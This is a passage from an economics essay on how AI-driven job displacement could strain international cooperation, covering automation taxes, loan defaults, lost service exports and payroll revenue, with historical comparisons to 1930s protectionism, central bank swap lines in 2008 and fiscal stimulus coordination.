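They prove that if $M$ of the $N$ firms decide together how much to automate, those firms automate $(s - M\ell/N)/k$. Suppose each of the ten firms is in a different country and some of the governments agree on the tax that maximises their own firms' joint profit.

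| Countries in the agreement | Tax per automated task | Automation inside the agreement | Automation outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 52.5% | 66.5% |
| 10 | 0.315 | 35% | – |

A government acting alone would choose no tax, because nearly all the benefit would go to firms abroad. A government that also cared about its workers' wages would choose some tax, but a lower one than would be best for all the countries together. Countries outside the agreement would benefit from its members' restraint without having to match it, so each would prefer the others to join.

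Leakage, where firms move taxed work abroad, makes the problem worse. If one country imposes the full tax of 0.315 but a firm there can run its AI in an untaxed country for an extra 0.05 per task, the firm moves the work and automates $0.70 - 0.035 - 0.05 = 0.615$ of its tasks. The tax reduces automation by only five percentage points and raises no money, and the country loses the data centre as well as the jobs.

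Countries would have to agree on what counts as an automated task before they could adopt a common tax. Tax authorities could easily count the clerks an insurer dismisses, but that count would miss a new insurer that uses AI from the start. They would need payroll and purchasing records, and would have to share them whenever work crossed a border. The right rate would also differ between countries. If benefits and new jobs replaced 70% of lost wages in one country, the formula would give a tax of 0.135 there, less than half the rate in the example. A minimum rate would therefore be easier to agree on than a uniform one, but every country with cheap electricity would have a reason to stay out.

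Border adjustment would let a group of countries tax automated work without waiting for the rest. Importers would pay the tax on the automated work in what they buy, and exporters would get it back. This is feasible for a carbon tax on steel because customs officers can weigh the steel and estimate the emissions per tonne. Translations and call-centre services are delivered electronically, and the foreign supplier need not reveal whether a person or a machine did the work. Governments could assume a standard level of automation for each service, but importers would then pay the tax even on the services of a Manila call centre that employed only people, unless the centre could prove that it used no machines. Exporters would regard such a charge as a tariff, and some politicians would support it for that reason.

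Even without leakage, AI job losses can cross borders when companies automate work done abroad. When an American bank replaces a thousand workers in Manila with AI, shops in Manila lose those workers' spending. The United States loses almost no demand and no payroll tax, so its government has little reason to discourage the replacement. Governments would therefore be more willing to tax the automation of their own citizens' jobs than the automation of jobs abroad.

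### From lost wages to loan defaults

Job losses would affect spending before they affected banks. For example, a couple might take home $12,000 a month and pay $4,500 on their mortgage. If one of them lost an office job and their income fell to $7,000 including benefits, they would have $2,500 a month for everything else instead of $7,500. They would cancel their holidays and put off buying a car, then use up their savings, and might miss their first mortgage payment a year later. A bank watching only for missed payments would see the trouble late. If many couples in the same city had to sell their homes at once, prices would drop and the bank might not recover the full loan.

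Chen argues that many businesses would come under pressure at the same time. Software, payments, insurance and consulting companies earn part of their margins because customers find it tiresome to compare offers or switch suppliers. AI agents can do the comparing, which pushes those margins down. Private credit funds that lent to these companies could then suffer defaults while household spending was falling. The funds would lend less, other companies would be unable to refinance their debts and would lay off staff, and more households would lose income. Output might keep growing through much of this, so governments that relied on growth figures could react too slowly.

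Foreigners would share the losses because they own American mortgage bonds and invest in private credit. Unlike in an investment crash, cheap credit would not restore the borrowers' incomes. A swap line can help a foreign bank that is short of dollars, but not a borrower whose profession no longer pays enough to cover the mortgage.

The best-known account of such a crisis is a fictional scenario, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which the investment research firm Citrini Research wrote with Alap Shah and published in February 2026. It is written as if in June 2028 and does not estimate how likely any step is. In the scenario, American unemployment has passed 10%, share prices have fallen by more than a third, and lenders doubt whether well-paid professionals can repay their mortgages. India loses software contracts, its currency drops, and the IMF begins talks with its government. Hemenway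 Falk and Tsoukalas cite the piece as an example of the belief that nothing would stop such a spiral, and they use a model to suggest why firms might not stop it themselves.

Economists have several reasons to doubt such a fast collapse. Goldman's David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei said in October 2025, before the scenario appeared, that they were sceptical of the boldest claims about very high unemployment. Companies adopt AI more slowly than its abilities improve. About 25% of American workplaces used it by late 2026, though many probably used it for only a few tasks. Konrad Kording and Ioana Marinescu, whose work Marinescu presented at the IMF's workshop, expect many displaced workers to move into jobs that must be done in person. They think a sharp collapse in wages is unlikely without major structural change.

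Another objection is that lost wages become profits or lower prices, and somebody spends or invests much of that money. In Chen's equation for consumption, if workers spend 60 cents of each extra dollar and owners of capital spend 40 cents (illustrative values), moving 10% of national income from workers to owners reduces consumption by 2% of output. That is enough for a recession if nothing replaces it. At present, American investment in AI hardware would replace it, since that investment is 2.1% of output higher than in 2022, although much of the equipment comes from abroad. Chen's spiral is therefore most plausible if an investment crash ends that spending while wages are falling, because the economy would then lose both consumption and investment.

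### Lost service exports

India and the Philippines export work that AI does well, including software, accounting and customer support. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) describes automation beginning to take over workers' tasks there. The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). If foreign clients cancelled a fifth of that work, the country would lose $8 billion a year in foreign currency and, if staff fell in proportion, about 380,000 jobs. It would then have less to spend on imported fuel and food, and its currency would probably weaken.

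The World Bank found that more than 40% of Philippine jobs consist of routine tasks that could be automated, and that the risk of displacement by AI is higher than the country's income level would suggest, according to Manila Bulletin (2025).

So far, however, the Philippine industry has kept growing. Call-centre jobs can still be falling worldwide if rich countries are losing them faster than the Philippines is adding them. AI may even help offshore workers at first. Earlier research cited in Fortune (2026) found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks something similar may be happening with labour, because people can work across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. A company might first move a job from Ohio to Manila, where a worker with an AI assistant can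 do it more cheaply, and only later replace that worker with AI. Philippine employment could then stay strong until shortly before it fell.

Manufacturing might not offer these countries an alternative. Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants in the IMF's workshop expected cheap robots to bring some factories back to rich countries. That would make it harder for poor countries to grow richer by selling goods made with cheap labour, as many have done. The participants also expected less migration from poor to rich countries, so families would receive less money from relatives abroad. If adoption were slow and uneven, though, some displaced workers might move to countries that had not yet automated their jobs.

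In much of the developing world, people who lose a formal job can't afford to be unemployed. They sell food on the street or drive a taxi without a contract, so unemployment may hardly rise. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models this shift in a typical Latin American economy that imports its AI. In the model, cheaper AI creates formal jobs if it makes formal workers more productive, but if it replaces them, it pushes people into informal work, where they pay no income tax and have no social insurance. The paper cites an International Labour Organization and World Bank estimate that 2–5% of jobs in the region are at serious risk of automation, while 8–14% could become more productive. On those figures, the region could gain overall, although service exporters elsewhere, such as the Philippines, might still lose.

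### Payroll taxes and foreign profits

Governments collect much of their revenue from wages, so mass layoffs would reduce their income just as more people needed help. Suppose a German insurer pays €60,000 a year for a clerk, of which €27,000 goes to the state in income tax and social contributions. If the insurer replaces her with an AI service that costs €15,000 a year, its profit rises by €45,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the state collects €13,500 of that, half of what it has lost, and it also has to pay the clerk's unemployment benefit. If other insurers do the same and cut their prices to compete, the extra profit disappears and so does the tax on it. The €15,000 goes to an AI company that probably pays most of its tax in another country.

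Participants in the IMF's workshop recognised that the problem is therefore worst for countries that buy AI services rather than sell them. Raising company taxes would only partly make up the loss, because firms can move their profits to countries with lower rates. The participants preferred to tax people's income from capital and the unusually high profits of dominant companies. They also wanted benefits that did not depend on having had a job, since unemployment insurance protects few people when firms stop hiring.

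These views came from an exercise rather than a forecast. The organisers' timetable for AI progress came from the heads of leading AI companies and was much faster than most economists expected. They divided the participants into six groups, each with one scenario and one or two topics, such as trade or migration. Each group first considered what would happen if policies stayed the same, then how governments might respond. In the slower scenario, investors lost faith in AI companies in 2027, so even slow adoption brought financial trouble. Apart from the IMF, every institution on the participant list was from a rich country. A finance ministry from India or the Philippines might have given more attention to lost exports.

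The participants called for cooperation on taxes and technical standards, because production, capital and profits might otherwise concentrate in a few countries. But governments' interests would diverge more than in a financial crash, when most large economies lose and would benefit from a joint rescue. If AI replaced workers while the companies selling it prospered, the United States would collect tax on profits that other governments also wanted to tax, and it would lose money by agreeing to share them. The participants also thought rich countries could face greater political resistance to AI, since more of their workers do jobs it can affect. So the American government might have money to compensate its workers and be under strong pressure to do so, while the Philippine government would have to support laid-off call-centre staff without any AI profits to tax.

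## The 1930s: how a slump turned into protectionism

Governments that can do little else for the unemployed may restrict imports, and many did so in the early 1930s. Most of the new barriers followed a banking crisis in 1931, a year after the American tariff that usually gets the blame. The countries that restricted trade most tended to be those on the gold standard, a monetary rule that limited how far they could cut interest rates.

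### The first tariff

The United States raised its tariffs for reasons that predated the slump. *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke, 2021) traces the policy to American farmers, who had borrowed to expand during the First World War and ran into trouble when European farms recovered and crop prices fell. The Republicans promised them protection in the 1928 election. Congress began hearings in January 1929, months before the stock market crash, and senators traded votes until the bill covered a long list of products. By that autumn, 35 countries and colonies had protested. President Hoover signed the Smoot-Hawley Act anyway in June 1930. It raised the average tariff on taxable imports from 40% to 47%, according to *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression* (Eichengreen and Irwin, 2009).

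A game with two countries shows why each might raise tariffs even though both would do better with open trade. The numbers are invented, and the first in each pair is country A's payoff.

| | B stays open | B raises a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays open** | 10, 10 | 6, 12 |
| **A raises a tariff** | 12, 6 | 7, 7 |

If B stays open, A gets 12 with a tariff and 10 without one. If B raises a tariff, A gets 7 with a tariff and 6 without one. So A does better with a tariff whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both raise tariffs and end up with 7 each instead of 10. Even if only A raises a tariff, their combined total falls, because A gains 2 while B loses 4.

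Repetition can change the result. Suppose the countries play every year, and each stays open until the other raises a tariff, after which it keeps its own tariff for good. Let $\delta$ be the value a government puts on a payoff next year relative to the same payoff this year. It will stay open if

$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 12+\frac{7\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least 0.4. A government that cares even half as much about next year as about this one would keep its market open. If the punishment lasts only one year, it has to be more patient. It gains 2 now and loses 3 next year, so $\delta$ must be at least two-thirds.

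A slump strains such an arrangement. If factories are idle and a lone tariff is worth 14 instead of 12, the required $\delta$ under permanent punishment rises from 0.4 to 0.57. A government that expects to lose the next election probably also cares less about later years. And the threat of retaliation works only if it matters to the people who set the tariff. A senator who voted for a duty on foreign shoes to please a town that made them had little reason to worry that Spain might stop buying cars from Detroit.

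### Retaliation against the United States

Canada, which sold 43% of its exports to the United States, raised duties on 16 products that made up nearly a third of American exports to Canada. It also cut duties on 270 goods from the British Empire. After Canada raised its duty on eggs from 3 to 10 cents a dozen, American egg sales there fell from 919,543 dozen to 13,662 dozen, according to a Cato Institute review of Douglas Irwin's book on the tariff. Italy at least doubled its duties on cars.

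Many countries had signed most-favoured-nation agreements, which required them to charge American goods no more than anyone else's. They got round these agreements by restricting products for which the limits would mainly affect the United States. Czechoslovakia, for example, allowed in 750 cars from each of its most-favoured partners. The United States reached that limit, but France never did.

To measure the effect, Mitchener and colleagues collected quarterly trade figures for 99 countries and colonies from 1925 to 1938. They used a gravity model, which predicts the trade between two countries from their other trade. Leaving out some control variables, it is

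$$\ln M_{ijt} = \gamma R_{ijt} + a_{it} + b_{jt} + c_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $M_{ijt}$ is what country $j$ imports from country $i$ in quarter $t$. $a_{it}$ captures anything that affects all of $i$'s exports in that quarter, $b_{jt}$ captures anything that affects all of $j$'s imports, and $c_{ij}$ is the usual level of trade between the two. $R_{ijt}$ equals 1 when $i$ is the United States and $j$ has retaliated. The coefficient $\gamma$ therefore shows whether retaliators cut their imports from the United States by more than the slump and their general tariffs would explain.

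In the published version of their paper, Mitchener and colleagues estimate that American exports to retaliating countries fell by 28–32%. Exports to countries that had only protested also fell, by 15–22% in the 2021 version. Separate figures for 104 products show that retaliators cut their imports of the main American exports by a further third, and of cars by even more. The list of retaliators comes from a survey written in 1930, and historians still disagree about whether some of those countries would have raised tariffs anyway. But a country that only wanted to protect its own industry would have had less reason to single out American goods.

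Retaliation did not make the retaliators richer. Their gains from trade shrank by 8–16%, equivalent to well under 1% of income. Smoot-Hawley itself may have caused part of that loss, so it is hard to tell how much their own tariffs cost them. In the game above, a country that answers a tariff with a tariff gets 7 rather than 6, which makes the threat to retaliate believable. If retaliating costs a country money, the threat is easier to doubt.

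### The banking crisis of 1931

Relatively few countries raised tariffs in the year after Smoot-Hawley. The wave of protectionism began when central Europe's banking system failed, and it spread through the gold standard. A government on the gold standard promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold, and its central bank had to hold gold in proportion to the money it issued. If investors moved their gold elsewhere, the central bank had to raise interest rates to attract it back, even during a slump.

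Central banks were therefore competing for a limited stock of gold, about 60% of which belonged to the United States and France. If ten central banks all raise interest rates to attract gold, none gains much and all ten economies slow down. Eichengreen argues in *International Policy Coordination in Historical Perspective* that this failure to coordinate pushed prices down across the world and may have helped cause the Depression.

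Eichengreen and Irwin (2010) follow the crisis from country to country. Austria's largest bank, the Creditanstalt, failed in 1931, and foreign lenders became nervous about Germany, whose government depended on their loans. Investors rushed to exchange marks for gold. Germany responded with exchange controls, which required people to get official permission to buy foreign currency. It could have devalued the mark instead, but it owed war reparations in gold, so if the mark had lost a fifth of its gold value, every 100 marks of reparations would have become 125. Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of the early 1920s and feared another.

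The controls froze loans that British banks had made to German traders, and investors began to doubt Britain too. The Bank of England raised interest rates sharply but still lost gold. With unemployment rising, it was reluctant to raise rates further. In September 1931 Britain left the gold standard and let the pound fall. As many as twenty other countries followed.

British goods became cheaper in France and the Netherlands, which had stayed on gold. France added a 15% surcharge on British goods, and the Netherlands, traditionally a free-trading country, raised its duties by 25%. Twelve countries introduced exchange controls within two months. By the League of Nations' count, 23 countries made general tariff increases in the sixteen months from September 1931, and 32 imposed quotas, bans or import licences. The average tariff in 32 countries rose from 14.5% in 1928 to more than 22.5% in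 1932, according to *Two Great Trade Collapses* (O'Rourke, 2017). This average is customs revenue divided by the value of imports, which understates the increase because a tariff high enough to stop all imports of a product raises no revenue and so disappears from the average.

### Why some countries restricted trade more than others

A country losing gold in 1931 could push down wages and prices until its exports were competitive again, leave the gold standard, or stay on it and restrict imports. Few governments could survive falling wages and prices for long. Most also believed they should balance their budgets even in a slump, so they ruled out extra public spending. Eichengreen and Irwin mainly argue that countries on the gold standard used trade barriers as a substitute for the monetary policy they had given up. They sort most countries into three groups.

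| Group | Examples | Currency | Trade policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling bloc | Britain, Sweden, Norway | Mostly left gold in 1931 | Small tariff increases, except in Britain |
| Gold bloc | France, Belgium, Switzerland | Stayed on gold until 1935 or 1936 | Higher tariffs and many quotas |
| Exchange-control countries | Germany, Austria, Hungary | Mostly kept their official gold value | Permits to buy foreign currency, sometimes with higher tariffs |

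They tested the claim on 40 countries by comparing the change in each one's average tariff $\tau$ between 1928 and 1935 with the share of its 1928 gold value that its currency had kept:

$$\Delta\log(1+\tau) = a + b\times(\text{share of gold value kept}) + e$$

They estimate $b$ at 0.09. Suppose two countries start with the same tariff, but one maintains its currency's value in gold while the other halves it. If the second country's tariff is 15% in 1935, the equation predicts about 20% for the first.

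The causation could run the other way if governments that disliked free trade also liked gold. Eichengreen and Irwin therefore used two older facts that helped determine which countries stayed on gold. Countries that had suffered high inflation after the war were afraid to leave, and so were countries with international financial centres to protect. The tariffs of the 1930s could not have caused either fact. The estimates of $b$ based on them are larger, between 0.13 and 0.35, which would put the first country's tariff anywhere from 23% to 37%.

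The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Currency policy alone explains only about a tenth of the variation in tariff changes. The same test for 1928 to 1932 finds no clear relationship. Eichengreen and Irwin say many countries had barely begun to change their trade policy by then, but this is hard to reconcile with the League's count of measures up to the end of 1932. The evidence therefore better explains which countries had high tariffs in 1935 than which ones raised them first.

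Other barriers show the same pattern. In the eight countries for which the League of Nations calculated figures in 1937, quotas covered a larger share of imports in the gold bloc than in the sterling bloc. In a sample of 21 countries, those with exchange controls imported about 23% less than the change in their output would predict.

Britain had left gold and could cut interest rates, yet in February 1932 it imposed a 10% tariff on most imports from outside its empire. The economist John Maynard Keynes had supported a tariff while Britain was on gold, as the only available way to raise demand, and dropped the idea after Britain left. But the Conservatives, who had wanted tariffs for decades, had gained influence in the October 1931 election, and officials feared that foreigners would withdraw their money and the pound would collapse. A government with better ways to raise demand may still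 choose protection if its voters or its ruling party want it.

### Devaluation and the London conference

A country that devalues alone takes export orders from other countries. But it can also cut interest rates, and as it recovers it buys more from them. Eichengreen and Irwin think the lost orders mattered more in the 1930s, so each country that left the gold standard put more pressure on those that remained.

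If every country devalues against gold by the same proportion, they can all issue more money and none loses orders to the others. Suppose a central bank owns a million ounces of gold at $20 an ounce and must hold gold worth 40% of the money it issues. It can issue up to $50 million. If the government raises the official price to $30, the same gold supports $75 million. If its neighbour does the same, the exchange rate between them doesn't change, and both can cut interest rates. When every country raises tariffs, the competitive gains also cancel out, but the trade barriers remain.

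By 1936 most countries had reached roughly this position, but one at a time, and many had put up trade barriers along the way. *Currency Wars and Trade* (Mitchener and Wandschneider, 2025) finds that a country's trade fell by more than 21% after it devalued, and attributes this to the loss of a common monetary standard. But Eichengreen and Irwin found that import volumes fell much more in countries whose currencies kept their gold value. Both findings could be right if devaluation made trade riskier but also helped the economy recover.

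In June 1933, 65 nations met in London for the World Economic Conference, where they had a chance to agree on currencies and tariffs. The United States had left the gold standard two months earlier and wanted its prices to rise. France still feared inflation and wanted stable exchange rates. President Roosevelt sent a message condemning the "old fetishes of so-called international bankers", and the conference broke up without a solution. *'The Fetishes of So-Called International Bankers'*, a history of the preparations, says only that he "allegedly" caused the failure, and notes that central bank cooperation had been an issue since the autumn of 1932. Herbert Feis, one of the American delegates, had expected little from what he called a "cafeteria crush", according to Gresham College's *The Great Depression and 'Embedded Liberalism'*.

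The delegates disagreed about what had caused the slump, so they could not agree on a cure. They also met nearly two years after the pound fell. By then many industries depended on protection and would have opposed any government that tried to remove it.

### How much of the fall in trade came from barriers

Trade would have fallen sharply even without new tariffs, because people had less money to spend. *Trade Barriers and the Collapse of World Trade During the Great Depression* (Madsen, 2001) uses data from 17 countries to estimate what caused the fall between 1929 and 1932. Lost income reduced world trade by about 14%, deliberate tariff increases by 8%, and quotas and similar barriers by 6%. Falling prices reduced it by another 5%, because many tariffs were a fixed sum per item. A duty of 10 cents on a $1 shirt, for example, rose from 10% to 20% of the price when the shirt fell to 50 cents.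 Together, trade barriers reduced trade by about 19%, somewhat more than lost income did.

Most other estimates give barriers a smaller role. American imports fell by 41% between the spring of 1930 and the summer of 1932, and Irwin calculated that they would have fallen by about 32% even if tariff rates had not changed. His paper *The Smoot-Hawley Tariff* attributes nearly a quarter of the fall to tariffs, including the effect of falling prices, and less than half of that to the act itself. *When Britain Turned Inward* (De Bromhead and colleagues, 2019) also finds that protection explains about a quarter of the fall in British imports.

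The gap arises partly because Madsen attributes any worldwide fall in trade that his other variables don't explain to quotas and similar barriers. Some of that fall may have had other causes, such as a shortage of credit for exporters. A quarter is probably the safer figure for Britain and the United States, but neither used exchange controls to restrict imports, and the share was probably higher in countries that did.

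Barriers had a larger effect on who traded with whom. O'Rourke, who worked on the British study, reports that the empire supplied 39% of Britain's imports in 1935 and would have supplied only 30–32% under 1930 trade policy. The share of Japan's exports going to its colonies Korea and Taiwan rose from 17% in 1929 to 33% in 1938. Countries without large empires began to worry about access to raw materials, and observers at the time thought this added to the tensions that led to war. Trade lost to falling incomes returns when incomes recover, but a division into rival blocs may remain.

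### Kindleberger's missing stabiliser

The historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the Depression on a lack of leadership. In *The World in Depression* (1973) he wrote that "for the world economy to be stabilized, there has to be one stabilizer". According to a review from the Independent Institute, he thought that in a crisis this country would keep its market open to goods that others could not sell, keep making long-term loans abroad, and provide emergency loans to stop a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but no longer had the money. Eichengreen and DeLong write in their preface to a later edition that the United States could afford to do it but did not yet see it as its job. The Smoot-Hawley tariff closed the American market just when other countries most needed it.

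Eichengreen (1996), in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*, sets out three objections:

- The political scientist Robert Keohane questioned the theory's logic and how widely it applied. He argued that several countries could cooperate without a dominant one if institutions helped them to check that everyone kept their promises.
- Economic historians, including Eichengreen himself, blamed poor cooperation and the imbalances left by the war rather than a missing leader.
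- Some financial economists denied that markets need a stabiliser at all. They thought that the expectation of a rescue encourages the risks that make one necessary.

Eichengreen rejects the last objection. Suppose a country owes foreigners $20 billion and has $8 billion in reserves. If its lenders are patient, it can pay the interest indefinitely. If they all demand their money at once, the reserves cover only 40% of the debt, so each lender has good reason to demand repayment first. Lenders' reasonable fear that others will pull out can therefore ruin a borrower who would otherwise have paid. An emergency loan would stop the panic, but it could also make lenders more careless next time.

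The events of 1931 fit this account of panics well and support Kindleberger's case for an emergency lender, but several central banks acting together could have filled that role. Relying on one country is also risky because the trouble can start there. When the Federal Reserve tightened credit in 1928, it drained gold from the rest of the world.

### The repair after 1934, and what depended on gold

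The United States began to lower its tariffs a year after it left the gold standard. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president lower duties in return for cuts by other countries, without asking Congress to approve each agreement. This made it harder for senators to trade votes and gave exporters a reason to support lower tariffs. Within four years the agreements had undone most of the Smoot-Hawley increase.

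In the Tripartite Agreement of September 1936, Britain and the United States promised in effect not to devalue further in response to France's coming devaluation. The agreement consisted of parallel, non-binding statements, but it was much easier to reach than a deal among 65 nations. France cut its tariffs by 15–20% the next month, and Switzerland cut many of its tariffs by more than half. The exchange-control countries, which had never formally left gold, kept their restrictions for the rest of the decade.

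The gold standard was a major reason trade barriers spread so suddenly in 1931. In 2026 most large economies have floating currencies, so their central banks can cut interest rates without losing gold, although high inflation may make them hesitate. Governments can also borrow to spend, as many did in 2008. Eichengreen and Irwin point out that the choice between these policies affects who is tempted by protection. When a country cuts interest rates and its currency falls, its neighbours want barriers. When it borrows to spend, its neighbours benefit, but its own voters may object to the money being spent on foreign goods.

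Other parts of this history did not depend on the gold standard. Congress wrote Smoot-Hawley before the slump, when the United States had plenty of gold, and Britain adopted its tariff after leaving gold. The incentives in the tariff game would also be the same today. Germany's foreign debts limited its freedom to devalue in 1931, and countries with large dollar debts still face that limit.

After an investment crash, most rich countries would have the tools that governments lacked in 1931. After a displacement shock, they could again lack adequate tools, since cheap credit would not bring back the lost jobs. Some people in the 1930s blamed machines for unemployment and proposed restricting them, but tariffs had an older and better-organised lobby.

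## 2008 and 2020: when governments coordinated and when they did not

By 2008 most large economies had floating currencies, so they could fight a slump without the trade barriers that many governments had used in the 1930s. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, the Federal Reserve lent other central banks more dollars than ever before. G20 leaders promised not to raise new trade barriers but kept that promise only in part. When the pandemic struck in 2020, the Federal Reserve resumed this lending within weeks, while dozens of governments stopped their manufacturers from exporting medical goods.

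### One swap, from the first exchange to repayment

Foreign banks ran short of dollars in 2007 because they had bought American investments with money borrowed for short periods. *The Federal Reserve's Financial Crisis Response C* (Wiggins and Metrick 2015) cites an estimate that large European banks depended on $1.1–1.3 trillion of such funding. That August, lenders began to fear losses on American mortgages, and few would lend to a bank for more than one night. American banks still had their customers' dollar deposits, but most foreign banks had few.

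On 12 December the Federal Reserve opened swap lines of $20 billion for the European Central Bank (ECB) and $4 billion for the Swiss National Bank. The ECB's first loan, whose dates and amounts appear in Clark (2008), in *Treasury and Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations*, went as follows:

1. On 17 December the ECB auctioned $10 billion to banks in the euro area for 28 days. It charged them the rate set in the Federal Reserve's own auction for American banks that day, which was 4.65% according to the Federal Reserve (2007).
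2. On 20 December the Federal Reserve gave the ECB $10 billion in exchange for euros of the same value. At $1.44 per euro (a round figure), that was €6.94 billion. The ECB lent the dollars to the banks and took collateral from them.
3. On 17 January 2008 the ECB returned the $10 billion and got back its €6.94 billion, whatever the market exchange rate was by then.
4. The ECB also passed on the interest it had earned from the banks, about $36 million ($10 billion × 0.0465 × 28/360). The Federal Reserve paid no interest on the euros.

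The ECB borrowed another $10 billion on the day it repaid the first loan. New York Fed figures show that it owed nothing by 28 February and was borrowing again a month later.

The Federal Reserve took very little risk. If a French bank had failed, the ECB would have borne the loss and would still have owed the $10 billion. A fall in the euro would not have mattered either, because the currencies were swapped back at the original exchange rate. The Federal Reserve would have been left holding euros only if the ECB itself had failed to pay. The Federal Reserve could also refuse any request to draw on a line (Federal Reserve 2010). Foreign central banks repaid every loan in full, according to the Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines*.

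### From two partners to fourteen

The early swap lines were too small. In the first half of 2008, European banks bid for far more dollars than the ECB could offer. After Lehman failed, the Federal Reserve raised the total available from $67 billion to $620 billion in less than four weeks, and in mid-October it removed the limits for four central banks. The dates below come from *The Federal Reserve's Foreign Exchange Swap Lines* (Fleming and Klagge, 2010), and the amounts come from the New York Fed.

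| Central banks | Line opened | Limit at the end of 2008 | Borrowed at the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area | December 2007 | None | $291 billion |
| Switzerland | December 2007 | None | $25 billion |
| Japan | September 2008 | None | $123 billion |
| Britain | September 2008 | None | $33 billion |
| Australia, Denmark, Norway, Sweden | September 2008 | $15–30 billion each | $71 billion in total |
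| Canada | September 2008 | $30 billion | 0 |
| South Korea | October 2008 | $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Brazil, Mexico, Singapore | October 2008 | $30 billion each | 0 |
| New Zealand | October 2008 | $15 billion | 0 |

Lending peaked in December 2008 at more than $580 billion, over a quarter of the Federal Reserve's assets. Wiggins and Metrick also give a total of $10 trillion for the whole programme, but that figure counts every renewal as a new loan. An overnight loan of $1 billion that a bank renews for 30 days adds $30 billion to the total.

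Fleming and Klagge tested whether the swap lines helped by comparing the rates at which foreign and American banks could borrow dollars for three months. The gap was close to zero before August 2007. It widened in the spring of 2008, when the ECB and the Swiss National Bank had too few dollars to lend, and reached a record after Lehman failed. It began to narrow in November, once banks could borrow as much as their collateral allowed, and by late January 2009 it was between 0.02 and 0.06 percentage points. Governments were rescuing banks at the same time, so the narrowing can't all be attributed to the swap lines. But a line could apparently calm investors even if nobody used it. The cost of insuring Brazilian and Mexican government debt fell after the Federal Reserve announced their lines, although neither country had used its line by the end of the year.

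Eight G20 countries, including China, India, Indonesia and Turkey, got no swap line. *Bankers' Trust*, a book on central bank cooperation, describes the programme as selective in its chapter *This Time Is Different?*. It notes that other central banks offered swaps on a much smaller scale, mostly within their own regions.

### The joint rate cut

On 8 October 2008 the Federal Reserve, the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland announced interest rate cuts in a joint statement. The ECB lowered its main rate by half a percentage point to 3.75% (ECB, 2008). Japan's central bank expressed support but did not cut. China's central bank cut its rates by 0.27 percentage points the same day, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Seven Major Central Banks Cut Interest Rates* (2008).

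Because the central banks cut rates together, exchange rates barely had to move, so no country gained exports at the others' expense, as the first to devalue had done in the 1930s. Agreeing was easy, though, because each bank already wanted lower rates for its own economy. Oil prices were also falling, and the banks said in their statement that inflation was easing, which would be harder to say in 2026.

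### Why stimulus invites free riding

Government spending is harder to coordinate because much of its benefit goes abroad. Suppose the government of a small country borrows $1 billion to build roads. The builders save 30% of what they earn and spend another 30% on imports, so $400 million goes to other local businesses. Those businesses and their staff do the same, which leaves $160 million for the next round, and so on. If $s$ is the share saved and $m$ is the share spent on imports, output at home rises for each dollar spent by

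$$\frac{1}{s+m}=\frac{1}{0.3+0.3}\approx 1.7$$

For the world as a whole, imports are not a loss, because one country's imports are another's exports. Only saving takes money out of circulation, so world output rises by

$$\frac{1}{s}=\frac{1}{0.3}\approx 3.3$$

The country that borrowed the $1 billion therefore gains about $1.7 billion of output, and other countries together gain as much without borrowing. Suppose every government would borrow $1 billion only if this added at least $2 billion to output at home. None would act alone. If they all spent $1 billion, each would gain $3.3 billion, so all would welcome a joint programme. But a small country that stayed out while the others spent would still gain $1.7 billion by selling them more exports. Joining would add only another $1.7 billion, less than the $2 billion it requires, so it would rather stay out.

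Large economies have less reason to hold back, because they import less of what they buy. With an import share of 15%, the country would keep $2.2 billion and go ahead alone. Stimulus can also give governments a new motive for protectionism, since favouring domestic suppliers keeps more of the spending at home. The American stimulus act of February 2009 required the public works it funded to use American iron and steel, except where this would break US trade agreements.

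Real multipliers are uncertain and often smaller than these. *The Case for Global Fiscal Stimulus* (Freedman, Kumhof and colleagues, 2009) cites American studies in which spending 1% of output raised output by about 1% at first and by 2–3% a few years later. Studies of Europe found much smaller effects, and some cross-country studies found negative ones. This is partly because central banks may raise interest rates in response to extra spending, which the simple formula leaves out. Freedman and colleagues, who used a model of five world regions, agree that stimulus achieves more when many countries act together.

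### Did governments free ride in 2009?

The G20's leaders first met on 15 November 2008, in Washington. Their *Declaration of the Summit on Financial Markets and the World Economy* (2008) left governments to use fiscal measures "as appropriate", and the leaders never set a stimulus target for each country. The IMF recommended stimulus worth 2% of output in both 2009 and 2010. Its *Update on Fiscal Stimulus and Financial Sector Measures* (2009) put the G20's average at 2.0% in 2009 and 1.5% in 2010, with large differences between countries.

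| | Stimulus in 2009 (% of output) | Worsening of the budget balance since 2007 (% of output) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.2 | 3.9 |
| France | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Britain | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| Germany | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| United States | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| China | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| South Korea | 3.9 | 6.7 |

Even without new laws, government budgets support demand in a slump, because tax receipts fall and spending on benefits rises. Italy and France look like free riders when these effects are left out, but the last column includes them, and there Italy is close to China. Italy also had a large public debt, which made new borrowing riskier. South Korea depends heavily on trade and so had reason to hold back, yet it adopted one of the largest programmes. Governments seem to have spent what their own economies needed and their lenders allowed. Free riding probably played some part, but it is hard to find in these figures.

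### The London money

At their second summit, in London on 2 April 2009, the leaders did not agree on further stimulus. They promised $1.1 trillion for the IMF and other institutions instead, according to PBS News Hour's *G20 Pledges New IMF Aid, Passes on Stimulus Moves* (2009). The G20's *Declaration on Delivering Resources Through the International Financial Institutions* (2009) gives the details:

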